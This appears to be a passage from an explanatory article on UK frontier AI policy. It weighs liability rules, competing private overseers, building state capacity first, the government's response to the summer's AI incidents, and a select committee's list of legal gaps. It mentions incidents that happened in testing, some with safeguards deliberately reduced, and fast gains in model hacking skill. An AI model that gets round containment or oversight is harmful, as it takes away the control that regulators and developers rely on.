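Adding $200 million to the damages for each smaller accident would make the developer bear that cost. But the calculation depends on a probability, here 1 in 10,000, that nobody can estimate for AI. A developer that never had a small accident would also pay nothing before the large one.

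Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed competing private overseers in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. Clark and Hadfield thought that governments were too slow and had too little expertise to oversee developers themselves, and that competition would produce better methods. The FRONTIER Act's licensed organisations are a version of this idea. But overseers that compete for developers' business may be tempted to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies competed for banks' business and gave their top rating to many bad mortgage investments. Having the government assign overseers would remove much of that temptation, along with some of the competition.

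### Building state capacity first

Some legal researchers favour what they call "radical optionality". Governments would spend heavily now on expert staff, access to information, secure test facilities and whistleblower protection, but would put off imposing most duties on developers until they knew more. The researchers argue that a bad rule can be hard to remove, while a government with good information can write a good one quickly when it needs to.

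Narayan's October speech uses history to argue for state capacity. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. But the example also counts against waiting to legislate. The inspectors had a law to enforce and powers to enter factories, and experts without either would have changed very little.

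The AI Security Institute already has over a hundred technical experts but depends on companies for access to their models. A sensible version of this approach would immediately give officials powers to demand information and stop a dangerous project, which goes some way beyond building capacity alone, and would leave detailed precautions until later. How long officials can safely wait depends on how much warning they get before models develop dangerous skills. In hacking, models went from failing the institute's hardest test network to beating it every time within months.

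### What do the UK government and MPs want instead?

The government says Sobel's bill is not the right approach, as Stan reported. The day before Sobel introduced it, Narayan made the government's case in a written statement about the summer's incidents, including one at the AI Security Institute. Narayan wrote that they had all happened in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. On that view, developers need to contain their models better, and the law doesn't need to stop the models from improving. But Narayan also wrote that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' security standards, which suggests that those standards are too weak.

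The government's position has since shifted somewhat. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", though Breese wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that humans must stay in control of AI and proposed four principles: control at every level, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. Burnham wants other countries to adopt them during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham would put international principles before a British AI bill.

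The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants legislation sooner. It opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees. *Guardrails for growth*, its report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to see models, demand safety evidence before release, require incident reports or stop a deployment. The committee also wants controls on training and internal use, and stronger safeguards before a developer publishes a model's weights.

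The committee recommends combining five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. These don't include a ban on superintelligence. But filling the ten gaps would give Britain most of what a compliance regime needs, including the power to stop a project, without life sentences for research. Governments normally answer such reports within two months, so a reply is due around 18 January 2027.
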